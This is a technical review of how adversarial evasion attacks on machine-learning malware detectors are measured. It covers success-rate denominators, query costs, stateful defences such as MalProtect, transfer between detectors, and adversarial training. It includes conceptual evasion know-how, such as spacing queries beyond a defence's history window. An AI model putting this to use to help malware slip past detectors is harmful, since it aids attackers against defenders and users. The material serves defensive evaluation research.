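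In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte and colleagues pool the altered programs from all their attacks, including those that failed to evade the detector they were made for, and calculate the share that each detector flags. If an attacker makes ten versions of one malicious file and a detector catches nine, the pooled detection rate is 90%. But the attacker needs only one version to get through, so under worst-case scoring the detector has failed on that file. Pooling is reasonable for ranking detectors on the same collection, but it makes each detector look safer than it would be against an attacker who can pick the best attempt.

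Worst-case scoring makes sense only for attacks with the same threat model. Combining PGD and MalGuise would give 100% for the undefended detector, but that figure would not measure how often working malware evades it. Herzog and colleagues score five attackers separately. These range from one that adds pieces of benign apps at random to one with full knowledge of the model, and each can make at most 100 additions per app. The random attacker is a useful baseline because it shows how many apps would escape detection without any skill or knowledge on the attacker's part.

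Even with an equal budget, the test differs between detectors. Most of the attackers choose only from additions that change the features the target uses. The detectors designed by Herzog and colleagues had 7,694 distinct additions of this kind, and the older detectors in the comparison had 3,143. The escapes are also simulated, because the researchers add the known effects of each piece of code to an app's features without rebuilding the app.

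### Limits on computing time

Researchers simulate attacks largely because real ones are slow. According to Bostani and colleagues, a feature-space attack on an Android detector takes less than a tenth of a second per app, whereas an attack that produces a real altered app takes more than 200 seconds. Testing one model on 1,000 apps with the slower attack would take over 55 hours, and they had more than 1,000 models to test. They worked out in advance how each available change to an app affects its features, then applied those effects to the feature vectors, which cut the time to about a second per app.

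Without such a shortcut, the slowest detectors tend to get the weakest tests. Some of the detectors in *EXE-Bench* classify many altered copies or fragments of each file and take a majority vote, which makes every query slow. Attacking these detectors directly would have taken too much computation, so Ponte and colleagues tested them only on programs made to evade other models. They concede that this may favour the voting detectors. The robustness scores of these detectors also reflect a different decision rule, since the other detectors use a threshold set at a 1% false-positive rate.

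Tests have to cap the attacker's effort, and a cap can be realistic because criminals also have limited time. But the result holds only up to that cap. A detector that withstands 500 queries, the limit in *EXE-Bench*, may not withstand 5,000.

### What AttackBench found about uneven testing

The most systematic evidence on how much the quality of an attack matters comes from image classifiers. Cinà and colleagues noticed that each new attack seemed to beat its predecessors, but the comparisons used different models and measures, unverified copies of older attacks, and unequal amounts of computing. They collected 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks from six public software libraries and the original developers, and ran them on nine classifiers under the same conditions.

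Each attack could make at most 2,000 calls to the model per image, with each prediction and each gradient calculation counting as one call. The limit was on calls rather than steps because some attacks make two calls per step, and others restart several times or tune their own settings as they run.

To score the attacks, Cinà and colleagues first build an imaginary best attack by taking, for every image, the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found. They then draw the curve of robust accuracy against budget for each attack and for the imaginary one. Let ρ be the model's accuracy without an attack, ε₀ the budget at which the imaginary attack has fooled the model on every image, *A* the area under the curve of the attack being scored, and *A*\* the area under the curve of the imaginary attack. The score, which they call optimality, is

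(ρε₀ − *A*) / (ρε₀ − *A*\*).

The product ρε₀ is the area that would remain if an attack never succeeded. The score is therefore the accuracy an attack removes, as a share of what the best combination removes. An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 1, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0.

Only a few attacks scored close to 1, and none reached it on average across the models, so even the best single attack missed changes that another one found. Several scored far lower. Even with no limit on the size of the change, one implementation fooled the smaller-image classifiers on only 38% of images, while the best attacks of the same type succeeded on all of them. A researcher who used that implementation alone would have estimated the classifiers' robust accuracy at 62%, when the true figure was zero.

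Two implementations of the same attack could also give very different results. The APGD attack scored 90.9% in its developers' version but 26% in a popular library's version, which restarted more often by default and used up its calls before trying smaller changes. In another test, on larger images, the developers' version scored 36.2%, while a different library's version, which used a slightly different mathematical objective, scored 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash.

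*AttackBench* does not cover malware, and its exact scores would not carry over to attacks that edit programs, but the same problem clearly exists there. Before Scano and colleagues repaired the original PK-Greedy code, anyone who tested a new Android detector with it would have concluded that the detector was almost impossible to evade.

### What a paper has to state

Ponte and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations of Windows detectors cannot be compared with one another. The studies used anywhere from about a hundred samples to thousands, set their thresholds inconsistently, and sometimes tested ready-made models alongside newly trained ones. For a reader to compare an attack success rate with one from another paper, both papers need to state the following:

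- Which malware the researchers attacked, how many files there were, and how they chose them. *EXE-Bench* uses only programs that do not appear to be compressed or encrypted, for example, and Li and colleagues ran MalGuise only on 32-bit programs.
- The operating point, and the benign files used to set it. One of the hardened models in the study by Li and colleagues had an average attack success rate of 40% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, but 18% at a rate of 2%. Part of that gap may come from the different common sets.
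- What the rate divides by, which verdicts count as an escape, and whether failed attempts and broken programs count against the attacker.
- What the attacker knew and could change, and the budget, including its unit. A limit of 100 features is not the same as a limit of 100 added pieces of code.
- How hard the attack tried, in queries and computing time, and which implementation the researchers used.
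- How the attack performs against an undefended model. A low success rate on a new defence means little if the same code also fails on a model that others have evaded easily.
- The period covered, if the detector is retrained. Herzog and colleagues repeat their attacks every month for 30 months, because each update can make a detector easier or harder to evade.

Differences in the denominator are the easiest to correct, because readers can calculate all three rates themselves if a paper gives *N*, *D* and *E* for each budget and operating point. If one paper used a weaker attack or an easier set of files than another, comparing their results requires running the detectors again under the same conditions.

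## How many queries an attack needs

Many black-box attacks work by trial and error. The attacker submits an altered program to the detector, which counts as one query, then looks at the response and alters the program again.

Some detectors return a score and others only a verdict. A score is more useful to an attacker, because a drop from 0.95 to 0.80 shows that a change helped even though the detector still flags the program. A detector that returns only verdicts would return "malware" both times. Verdicts from several detectors can, however, be combined into a score. *Efficient Query-Based Attack against ML-Based Android Malware Detection under Zero Knowledge Setting* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2023) uses the share of VirusTotal's antivirus products that flag an app.

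### What a query costs

He et al., who designed the AdvDroidZero attack, limit queries because each one may cost money and raises the chance that someone notices the attack. *EvadeDroid* (Bostani and Moonsamy, 2021) adds that a detector may block suspicious queries. Live services are also slow. In Bostani and Moonsamy's tests of commercial antivirus products through VirusTotal, a query took four to seven minutes on average. Each query also gives the defender a copy of the altered program.

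An attacker who has a copy of the detector avoids these drawbacks, because queries then take only computing time and nobody else sees them. Ponte and colleagues expect many Windows detectors to run on ordinary laptops, where an attacker could install one too. Query counts therefore matter mainly for detectors available only as a remote service.

A low query count can also leave out work done elsewhere. *REPLICANT* describes an attack that learns on a surrogate model before it queries the target, and only the queries to the target put the attacker at risk.

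### Averages that leave out failures

Suppose an attacker tries to get ten malicious files past a detector, with a cap of 100 queries per file. Six evade it, after 5, 8, 10, 12, 20 and 30 queries, and the other four are still detected after 100. The six successes take 85 queries, a mean of 14.2 per file, but the attacker makes 485 queries in all, or 80.8 for every file that evades the detector.

The mean over successes makes the attack look more efficient than it is, because it leaves out the queries spent on failures, which are most of the total. It can even fall when an attack gets worse. If only the first three files had escaped, the mean would be 7.7. Dividing all queries by the number of successes avoids this, but the result depends on the cap. With a cap of 30, the same six files would have escaped, and the result would be 34.2 queries per success.

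As with perturbation budgets, a curve of success against queries is more informative than any single figure. In the example, the share of attacked files that have evaded detection reaches 30% after 10 queries, 50% after 20 and 60% after 30, then stays flat up to 100. Readers can use the curve to find the success rate at any lower cap, and can see that no more files evaded detection in the last 70 queries.

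The same problem appears in published results. He and colleagues compared AdvDroidZero with an attack that picks its changes at random from the same set. Against DREBIN, AdvDroidZero got 74 of 100 apps past the detector, while random choice got 54 past. Successful attacks took 9.04 queries on average with AdvDroidZero and 9.86 with random choice, so the query averages alone would suggest that the two are about equally good.

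In Bostani and Moonsamy's comparison of several attacks, Sparse-RS averaged 38 queries against Sec-SVM, the hardened version of DREBIN's classifier, while GenDroid averaged 336. But Sparse-RS evaded the detector with only 0.4% of the malware, compared with 14.5% for GenDroid.

He and colleagues also leave out apps on which the modification software crashed, as Pierazzi and colleagues did. Their appendix gives the number of apps that escaped, which makes it possible to compare the two ways of counting for DREBIN:

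| Cap on queries | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDroidZero, published success rate | 57% | 80% | 87% | 100% |
| AdvDroidZero, escapes among 100 apps | 45 | 60 | 71 | 74 |
| Random choice, escapes among 100 apps | 28 | 44 | 53 | 54 |

The published 100% is thus 74% of the apps the researchers set out to attack. Against a neural network trained on the same features, the published rate rose from 85% to 90% when the cap went from 30 to 40 queries, but escapes fell from 63 to 58. Extra queries cannot undo a success, so the researchers probably ran a separate attack for each cap, with more crashes in the last one. A single run at the highest cap would give results for every lower cap too and avoid this problem.

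### Published query costs

The table below counts AdvDroidZero's crashes as failures. The EvadeDroid figures come from the paper's final version, published in 2024. MaMaDroid is an Android detector that analyses which functions in an app call which others. MalGuise is the attack on Windows programs that Li and colleagues ran against a detector designed to cope with drift.

| Attack | Target | Feedback | Cap | Success rate | Mean queries | Year |
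|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvadeDroid | DREBIN | Score | 20 | 88.9% | 3 | 2024 |
| EvadeDroid | DREBIN | Verdict | 20 | 84.5% | 4 | 2024 |
| EvadeDroid | Sec-SVM | Verdict | 20 | 82.6% | 9 | 2024 |
| EvadeDroid | MaMaDroid | Verdict | 20 | 94.8% | 1 | 2024 |
| EvadeDroid | Five commercial antivirus products | Verdict | 10 | 63.6–100% | 1–2 | 2024 |
| AdvDroidZero | DREBIN | Score | 40 | 74% | 9 | 2023 |
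| AdvDroidZero | MaMaDroid | Score | 40 | 98% | – | 2023 |
| MalGuise | Drift-adaptive Windows detector | Score | 40 per search stage | 13% | – | 2026 |

Bostani and Moonsamy describe their averages as the queries needed to bypass a detector, which suggests that they cover only successful attacks. If so, and if every failed attack used all 20 queries, the number of queries per successful attack is higher but still low. It rises from 3 to about 5.5 against DREBIN when the attacker sees scores, and from 9 to about 13 against Sec-SVM when the attacker sees only verdicts.

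Some attacks need few queries partly because each change is large. EvadeDroid added between 54 and 90 new features to an app on average, depending on the detector. One query was usually enough against the antivirus products, and Bostani and Moonsamy attribute that success mainly to the changes themselves rather than the search. He and colleagues' results for random choice also suggest this. A low query count may therefore reflect an effective set of changes more than a clever search.

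The antivirus results also rest on small samples. The attack's lowest success rate, 63.6%, was against a product that had detected only 11 of the 100 original apps, so it represents seven escapes. He and colleagues also tested AdvDroidZero on VirusTotal, but there they counted an attack as successful if fewer products flagged the app than before. With a cap of 10 queries, the attack succeeded on 71 of 100 apps. They report 92% because they exclude 23 apps for which VirusTotal took too long to respond. The average number of products that flagged the 71 apps fell from 13.3 to 7.3, so many of these apps would still have looked suspicious to anyone who checked all the verdicts.

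Researchers use the term "query-efficient" loosely. Xu, Shao and colleagues apply it to their GenDroid attack, which averaged between 81 and 336 queries in Bostani and Moonsamy's tests. GenDroid evaded DREBIN with 95.5% of the malware, a higher rate than EvadeDroid's, but its averages show that its query cap was well above 20, so the comparison was not on equal terms.

*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports results for two black-box attacks against a defended malware detector. Square averaged 2,847 queries and succeeded 24.3% of the time, while HopSkipJump averaged 1,923 queries and succeeded 18.7% of the time. The paper credits the defence, but both attacks come from image recognition, and Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, found that query attacks from other fields do not work well on yes/no malware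 features. The high query counts may therefore be due as much to unsuitable attacks as to a strong defence.

*REPLICANT* (2026) is a harder test for Android detectors because its attacker sees only their verdicts. Its mean success rate across seven detectors was 78.8%. Earlier attacks reached only about 57% to 65% when the researchers gave them the same set of changes and the same limited access. Unlike most earlier comparisons, this one separates how well an attack uses its changes from how good those changes are.

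Query counts are harder to define for detectors that classify a program's sequence of system calls, because each query involves running the program, and a program that evades the detector in one run might not in the next. *Tarallo* therefore reports the share of runs that evade the detector, not the share of files. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers* (2020) describes an attack on such detectors that needs only the verdict but can also use a score if there is one.

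### Hiding scores

The simplest defence against query attacks is to return only a verdict, without a score. Bostani and Moonsamy ran EvadeDroid with and without scores against five Android detectors. Without scores, its success rate fell by 0 to 5.5 percentage points. A simpler version, which applied random changes until the verdict changed, did worse, but the largest drop was still only 13 points.

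Hiding scores is more effective against attacks that depend on them. AdvDroidZero may fail against detectors that hide their output, as He and colleagues acknowledge. However, an attacker can choose a different attack, and the results for EvadeDroid and *REPLICANT* show that attacks can often succeed using only the detector's verdicts.

*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) proposes another defence against attacks that use scores, but it concerns classifiers in general, so it applies to malware detectors only by analogy.

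### Rate limits

Rashid and Such assume that any real service would have a rate limit, which restricts how many queries a user can make in a given time, but they do not test one. Results at different query caps give a rough idea of the possible effect. When the cap was cut from 40 queries to 10, the number of apps that AdvDroidZero got past DREBIN fell from 74 out of 100 to 45. Against FD-VAE, an Android detector designed to resist evasion, cutting the cap from 30 to 10 reduced the success rate from 77% to 26%.

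These figures probably overstate what a rate limit would achieve. The experiments cap the total number of queries, but an attacker who reaches a daily limit can continue the next day or open another account. A limit low enough to stop an attack that needs one or two queries would also make the service useless to honest customers.

### Spotting runs of similar submissions

Query attacks tend to produce a series of related submissions, so a service can keep a history of queries and look for signs of an attack. Researchers call this a stateful defence. Early versions protected image classifiers and mostly looked for queries that were unusually similar to one another.

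Rashid and Such were the first to test defences of this kind on malware detectors. They used feature vectors from two Android collections and one Windows collection, and started the attacks from about 230 malicious samples in each. When the attacker had the detector's training data, average evasion rates against three older defences ranged from 19.3% to 71.3%. PRADA, which had the lowest rate, also wrongly flagged many benign programs. Rashid and Such attribute the poor results to the fact that attacks on malware detectors often replace features outright, so successive queries differ more than slightly altered copies of a picture do.

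Their own defence, MalProtect, measures how similar recent queries are, how many features they contain and share, and how much they differ from normal programs. A small model uses these measurements to decide whether an attack is under way. If it detects one, the service returns "malware" regardless of the classifier's output, so the attacker may not realise that the defence exists. Against the same attacker, MalProtect reduced the peak average evasion rate from 84% to 13% on one Android collection, from 91% to 6% on the other, and from 94% to 5% on the Windows data.

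Rashid and Such also tried an adaptive attack on the two Android collections, and it did not do significantly better. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single attack designed by the people who built the defence. The experiments also altered feature vectors rather than programs, so they did not show how the defence handles the changes that real attacks make.

A defence that relies on a pattern across queries may also detect an attack too late. MalProtect needed about six queries to recognise an attack on two of the collections and two on the third, while EvadeDroid often succeeds in fewer than six. The comparison is rough because the studies used different attacks and data, but such a defence has little to work with when the first or second query succeeds.

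An attacker could also spread queries out over time. MalProtect stores the last 10,000 queries from all users. A service that scanned 500,000 files a day would replace that whole history in about 29 minutes, so if an attacker waited longer than that between queries, each one would be gone before the next arrived. Storing a full day of queries would require 50 times as many comparisons, and checking a query against 10,000 others already took up to 0.6 seconds. Rashid and Such mention spaced-out attacks as future work and consider them less practical, because the attacker would have to know the size of the history.

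The false-alarm results are hard to apply to a real service. MalProtect raised few false alarms beyond those of the underlying classifier, but even in the mildest test, one query in ten was adversarial. The benign queries were also randomly chosen programs, whereas real customers may well submit many similar files, such as successive versions of an app.

Studies outside malware give reason to take this seriously. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) warns that similarity checks can flag harmless sequences, such as stills from a security camera, and describes a modified attack that got past Blacklight, one of the best-known stateful defences. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) also reports that adaptive attackers can keep their queries just different enough to avoid detection. Nobody has shown how often either problem would arise at a working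 malware-scanning service.

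## Whether evasion carries over to other detectors

An attacker who cannot query a detector, or does not want to send it many files, can alter malware until a surrogate model labels it benign, then submit the finished files to the real target. This succeeds only if the evasion transfers, meaning that files made to evade one detector also evade another. Adversarial images often transfer, but studies of malware have produced conflicting results, partly because they calculate transfer in different ways.

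### Calculating a transfer rate

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made against one detector that also evade another. Suppose that 100 altered files evade detector A and 40 of them also evade detector B. Counting all 100 files gives a transfer rate of 40%. If B already missed 15 of those 40 before alteration, those 15 are not evidence of transfer. Excluding them, 25 of the 85 files that B originally detected now evade it, a rate of 29%.

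This calculation assumes that B still misses all 15 after the change, but it may not, because an alteration can also make a file easier to detect. In *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024) altered 606 malicious Windows files to evade a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. MalConv flagged 459 of the original files and 541 of the altered versions. In a larger set of 1,148 files altered to evade the same random forest, it flagged 968 before the change and 968 after. These totals show only the net effect, so calculating an exact transfer rate requires the verdicts on each file before and after the change.

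Excluding engines that already missed the original app can greatly lower an attack's measured evasion rate. *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that altered Android apps bypassed an average of 36.69 of 60 antivirus engines on VirusTotal, but 26.31 engines had already missed the original apps. The attack therefore evaded about 10.4 of the 33.7 engines that had flagged the original apps, or 31%.

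### Why evasive files transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, developed the standard mathematical explanation and tested it on handwritten digits, faces and the DREBIN apps. Suppose an attacker moves a feature vector a small distance ε in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score fastest. Let ‖*g*‖ be the length of the target's gradient at that point, and θ the angle between the gradients of the two models. The target's score then falls by approximately

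ε × ‖*g*‖ × cos θ.

The change works as well as one designed for the target if the gradients point the same way (cos θ = 1), and has almost no effect if they are at right angles (cos θ = 0). The length ‖*g*‖ measures how sensitive the target is to small changes, so a sensitive model is vulnerable to attacks from many surrogates.

Simpler models typically make better surrogates because their scores vary more smoothly. A complex model's score can vary erratically between nearby points, and an attack may exploit a dip that exists only in that model. Demontis and colleagues also note that attacks transfer better if they push the score well past the threshold instead of stopping as soon as the verdict changes.

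The formula helps explain why transfer tables, which list how often evasion carries over from each detector to each of the others, are not symmetric. The angle between two models' gradients is the same in both directions, but the drop in score also depends on the length of the target's gradient. For example, if cos θ is 0.5 and the gradients of models P and Q have lengths of 2 and 0.4, a change of size 1 made on Q lowers P's score by 1.0, while one made on P lowers Q's score by only 0.2. The transfer rates may also differ because the two models have different thresholds.

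Sun and colleagues found that evasion carried over more in one direction than the other between detectors that use DREBIN's features. Their support vector machine detected none of the apps made to evade a random forest, but the random forest detected 83.75% of those made to evade the support vector machine.

Decision trees have no useful gradient, so Sun and colleagues compared which features had the most influence on each detector. Their measure combines how far a feature can move the score with how many apps it pushes towards a malicious verdict. Among three detectors, attacks generally transferred more often between those that shared more high-influence features. One pair did not fit this pattern, which they attribute to the random forest's reliance on features that the attack could not change (26 of the 75 it had selected). The pattern is plausible, but it rests on only three detectors,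 all using the same feature space.

### A large test on Android

Transfer should also be more likely when the two detectors have similar models and training data, as *Phantomware* states. *REPLICANT* makes it possible to separate these factors. It combined seven types of classifier, three feature spaces and two training years, which gave 1,764 pairs of surrogate and target. It tested only malware that every classifier caught before the attack, so the results need no correction for files the target had already missed.

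| How surrogate and target differ | Apps that evaded the target |
|---|---|
| Different training apps from the same year | 59.4% |
| Different training years | 59.4% |
| Different types of classifier | 44.7% |
| Different feature spaces | 42.5% |
| Different in year, type and feature space | 41.3% |

Even when the surrogate had the same design and features as the target, about four in ten apps failed to evade the target. One likely reason is that the attack stops once the surrogate labels an app benign, which may leave the app only just past the threshold. Training the two models on apps from different years made no difference, so an attacker's data may not need to be very similar to the defender's. Using a different type of classifier or a different feature space lowered the evasion rate by about 15 to 17 percentage points, and changing everything at once lowered it only slightly more.

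Evasion rates varied widely around these averages. When everything differed, only 4.2% of apps evaded DRMD, the hardest target. DRMD is a detector trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good decisions.

Differences in feature-space size also make transfer asymmetric. RAMDA has 379 features in this study, and the other two detectors have at least 10,000. Changes found by attacking RAMDA affect only a small part of a larger detector's input, while many changes found by attacking the larger detectors don't affect RAMDA's features. *REPLICANT* therefore attributes the lower success rates against RAMDA to this mismatch, not to any special robustness.

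Averaged over all pairs, 43.3% of the finished apps evaded the target. When the same attack could query the target up to 20 times per app and keep adjusting, it succeeded 78.8% of the time, as reported earlier. Much of its success therefore came from the target's feedback.

### Conflicting results on Windows

The evidence on Windows malware is harder to reconcile. In *MAB-MALWARE*, Song, Li and colleagues (2020) made one set of files to evade MalConv and another to evade boosted trees trained on EMBER features, then tested each set on the other model and on three commercial antivirus products. In *URET*, Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2023) made 38 files to evade an EMBER classifier and submitted them to VirusTotal.

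*Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (Kozák, Jureček and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of altering files to evade boosted trees. Two were generators that learn which changes work, the paper's own and one by Song and colleagues, and the third was making random changes. The study by Salman and colleagues included ssdeep, a tool that flags files resembling known malware.

| Study | Files made to evade | Tested on | Result |
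|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | MalConv or EMBER trees | The other model | Over 80% evaded |
| Song and colleagues | MalConv or EMBER trees | Three commercial products | Under 7% evaded |
| Kozák and colleagues | EMBER trees | MalConv | 60.1% evaded with Song's generator, 11.4% with their own, 7.7% with random changes |
| Kozák and colleagues | EMBER trees | Eight commercial products | 2.61% evaded with Song's generator, 2.31% with their own, 11.65% with random changes |
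| Eykholt and colleagues | EMBER classifier | VirusTotal engines | Average detection fell from 82% to 58% |
| Salman and colleagues | MalConv | Random forest on EMBER features | Detection fell from 77% to 74% |
| Salman and colleagues | MalConv | ssdeep | Detection fell from 100% to 97% |

Salman and colleagues conclude that evasion generally does not transfer between malware detectors, and they attribute this to differences in feature space. But Song and colleagues found a transfer rate above 80% between MalConv and the EMBER trees, which also use different features. They mention no correction for files the second model had already missed, but this is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Even if the second model had missed half the original files, correcting for them would only lower an 80% rate to 60%.

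The changes made to the files are a better explanation. Kozák and colleagues kept the source and target the same, and the share of files that evaded MalConv still ranged from 7.7% to 60.1%. These are percentages of the files submitted to MalConv. If those included files that had failed to evade the decision trees, then up to 79% of the files from Song's generator that did evade the trees also evaded MalConv, which is close to Song's own result.

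According to Song and colleagues, their files evaded both models mainly because the changes shifted each file's overall distribution of data. Such a shift would affect both the raw bytes and EMBER's summary statistics. Most of the files that Salman and colleagues made to evade MalConv differed from the originals by less than 10%, which may have been too little to affect a second detector.

Some of the failures to transfer in Salman's study are also weak evidence that evasion does not carry over. The attack on the random forest only reduced that model's own detection rate from 60% to 46%, so there was little evasion to transfer. The much stronger attack on MalConv is a better test. It reduced MalConv's detections by a net 1,158 and the random forest's by 90. If the forest had originally caught its usual 77% of the 1,158 files, and all 90 losses were among them, the transfer rate would be about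 10%.

The detection rate for ssdeep started at 100% because its database contained the original version of every test file. The altered files still resembled their originals, but the test did not measure whether ssdeep would catch malware missing from its database.

In Eykholt and colleagues' study, the fall from 82% to 58% means that commercial engines lost about 29% of their detections. That is far more than the 2% to 3% evasion rate of the learned generators against commercial products. The choice of targets may explain part of the difference. Kozák and colleagues chose eight leading products, whereas Eykholt and colleagues averaged over the engines on VirusTotal. Among the six engines that Eykholt and colleagues reported separately, the share of detections lost ranged from 3% to 44%. These figures are also imprecise because they are based on only 38 files.

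The lack of a random baseline is a bigger problem. In the comparison by Kozák and colleagues, random changes evaded each of the eight products more often than either learned generator did. Their own generator chose from the same set of changes as the random one, so the available changes do not explain why it did worse. They conclude that boosted trees are a poor surrogate for commercial products. It also follows that a file may evade a second detector for reasons unrelated to the first, such as the second detector's sensitivity to changes of that kind.

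Sun and colleagues provide similar evidence for Android. When they chose features by how common these were in benign and malicious apps, without using a detector, the average number of engines that flagged an app fell by 6.3. That was more than half the drop of 10.4 they got by choosing features according to their influence on a detector.

Files broken by the alterations could inflate some of these results. One of the changes available to Kozák's random generator preserved behaviour in only 66 of 100 test programs. The changes that Eykholt and colleagues used draw on the same earlier work as gym-malware, and Song and colleagues found that 63% of the files they altered with gym-malware's tools either stopped running or behaved differently.

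In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to imitate a random forest, then used it to alter vectors of 30 features taken from EMBER files. An attack that took one step along the network's gradient evaded the forest on up to 52.9% of files, compared with 45.2% for an attack that took many small steps. They argue that the many-step attack fits the neural network too closely. This is plausible, but that attack also made changes that were 21% smaller on average, which could explain its lower rate.

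The rates Alevcan and colleagues report cover benign files as well as malware, and include the 11.8% of files that the forest misclassified before the attack. If the forest still misclassified all of those files after the attack, the corrected rates are about 47% and 38%. Alevcan and colleagues also define a transfer score as the success rate against the target divided by the success rate against the surrogate. This ratio does not track whether the attack succeeds on the same files against both models, and it can exceed 1. Their published scores imply a success rate of about 66% against the surrogate at every budget, although they describe that rate as rising with the budget.

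### VirusTotal as a measuring instrument

VirusTotal is a convenient way to test files on commercial products, but some of its engines rely on signatures rather than machine learning, as Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge. If an engine recognises the original by an exact fingerprint, almost any edit could defeat it, and researchers would learn nothing about a classifier's weaknesses. A useful control would be a harmless edit made without regard to any detector.

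The number of engines that return a verdict also varies by file, from 51 to 72 in Salman and colleagues' tests. If an engine that flagged the original returns no verdict on the altered version, the share of engines that flag the file can change even when every other verdict stays the same. Before-and-after comparisons should therefore include only engines that returned a verdict on both versions.

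Averages can also be ambiguous. Eykholt and colleagues report that the lowest detection rate fell from 50% to 6%, and attribute the 6% to a single engine. But one of the six engines they list separately caught only 43% of the originals, below the supposed minimum of 50%. The figures may instead describe the share of engines that flagged each file, in which case the 6% would mean that 94% of engines missed a particular altered file, not that one engine missed 94% of the altered files.

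Salman and colleagues altered malware to evade detectors and harmless programs to trigger them. More VirusTotal engines flagged the harmless programs after the changes. Fewer flagged the malware, but for most files at least half still did. Some engines may have reacted to signs of tampering, in which case an alteration that hides a file from one product could expose it to another.

Submitting files to VirusTotal can affect later measurements, because many antivirus companies retrain their models on files submitted there. Song and colleagues avoided the service for this reason. An experiment repeated a few months later may test retrained models on files they have already seen. Readers also often cannot tell which products a study tested. Kozák and colleagues withheld the product names, partly to comply with VirusTotal's policies.

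VirusTotal can affect a study's results even when none of its engines is the target, because researchers use its verdicts to label their data. When *REPLICANT* raised the number of engines that had to flag an app as malware from two to four, the average success rate of its query attack rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. The paper explains that the stricter rule made malware easier to classify, which produced better surrogates, and also let more malware into the test set.

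Installed antivirus products also do more than give a verdict on a file. Song and colleagues altered 30 samples of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, and ran those that evaded the static checks of three products. Two of the products blocked the samples as they ran. The third let all 30 encrypt files while it was offline, but detected every one when connected to the company's servers. Tests of complete live systems are rarer, and the one by Nasr and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer to the model Gmail uses to identify file types, not to one that identifies malware.

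## Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, which are programs altered to fool the model, to the ordinary training data. These examples are generated while the model is learning, and the model is trained to label them as malware. Adversarial training is the most common defence in research on malware classifiers. Nasr and colleagues also tried it on the model that Gmail uses to identify file types.

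### The min-max objective

Let *x* be a program's feature vector, *y* its true label and θ the model's parameters. The loss *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) is a number that grows as the model gives the true label a lower probability. Ordinary training looks for the θ with the smallest average loss. Adversarial training looks for the θ with the smallest average worst-case loss:

min over θ of E[ max *L*(θ, *x*′, *y*) ], where the inner maximum covers every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε.

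Here E is the average over the training data, ε is the perturbation budget and ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ is the size of the change. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the defender looks for parameters that keep the loss low despite that change.

The inner maximization problem is far too large to solve exactly. With 10,000 yes/no features and a budget of 50 changes, each program has more than 10¹³⁵ permitted vectors. Training therefore relies on an attack that searches for a vector with high loss, and a poor search produces a weak defence. The objective also doesn't cover changes larger than ε, and unless the defender restricts the search, it allows vectors that no working program could produce.

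### One training round

A round of adversarial training on malware goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled programs, both benign and malicious, as feature vectors.
2. Choose a share of the malicious ones, such as half.
3. Run an attack on each of these against the model in its current state, and keep the altered vector with the highest loss found within the budget.
4. Label the altered vectors as malware.
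5. Calculate the average loss over the batch, including the altered vectors.
6. Adjust the parameters slightly to reduce that loss, then start again with a new batch and the updated model.

Suppose the model gives a malicious app a 90% probability of being malware. With the usual logarithmic loss, the app's loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, so it hardly affects the parameters. If the attack lowers the probability to 20%, the loss rises to −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, and the app affects the update much more.

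### Retraining on stored examples

Adversarial retraining is a simpler method in which developers run an attack against a trained model, add the resulting examples to the training data and train the model again. Bostani and colleagues list ten malware studies that explored it.

Stored adversarial examples exploit the weaknesses of the old model. A model retrained on them may catch them all and still have new weaknesses that a fresh attack would find. Adversarial training instead attacks the current model in every round. Some defences fall in between, repeating the cycle of attack and retraining several times and keeping the old examples.

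### Two studies from 2023

Attacks on feature vectors, such as PGD, are thousands of times faster than attacks that produce real programs. Adversarial training would be much faster if training on feature vectors that no real program could have also protected a model against real attacks. Two studies published in 2023 reached different conclusions about whether it does.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, studied text classification, botnet detection and malware classification. They conclude that unrealistic examples, which take little computation to generate, can harden a model against realistic attacks, but only under specific conditions. According to Bostani and colleagues' summary of the malware results, models trained on unrealizable examples were less robust to realistic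 attacks than models trained on realizable ones. Adversarial training had only a slight effect on clean performance.

*Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) sped up several attacks on real programs enough to use them in training detectors that read a file's raw bytes. Training on unrealistic attacks also gave useful protection, although performance on unmodified files fell significantly. A 2023 progress report on the project from the research portal CPS-VO, *Securing Safety-Critical Machine Learning Algorithms*, adds that data augmentation alone did not stop the strongest attacks. Training on low-effort versions of an attack usually helped against the full version, and in the best case it cut one attack's success rate from 90% to 5%. Training on some attacks also increased robustness to others.

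These findings can both be true. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that unrealizable examples helped less than realizable ones, and Lucas and colleagues found that unrealizable examples helped but had a drawback. According to Bostani and colleagues, Dyrmishi's study left out some attacks that assume full knowledge of the model, and some of the changes in Lucas's study might not survive preprocessing.

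### More than 1,000 Android models

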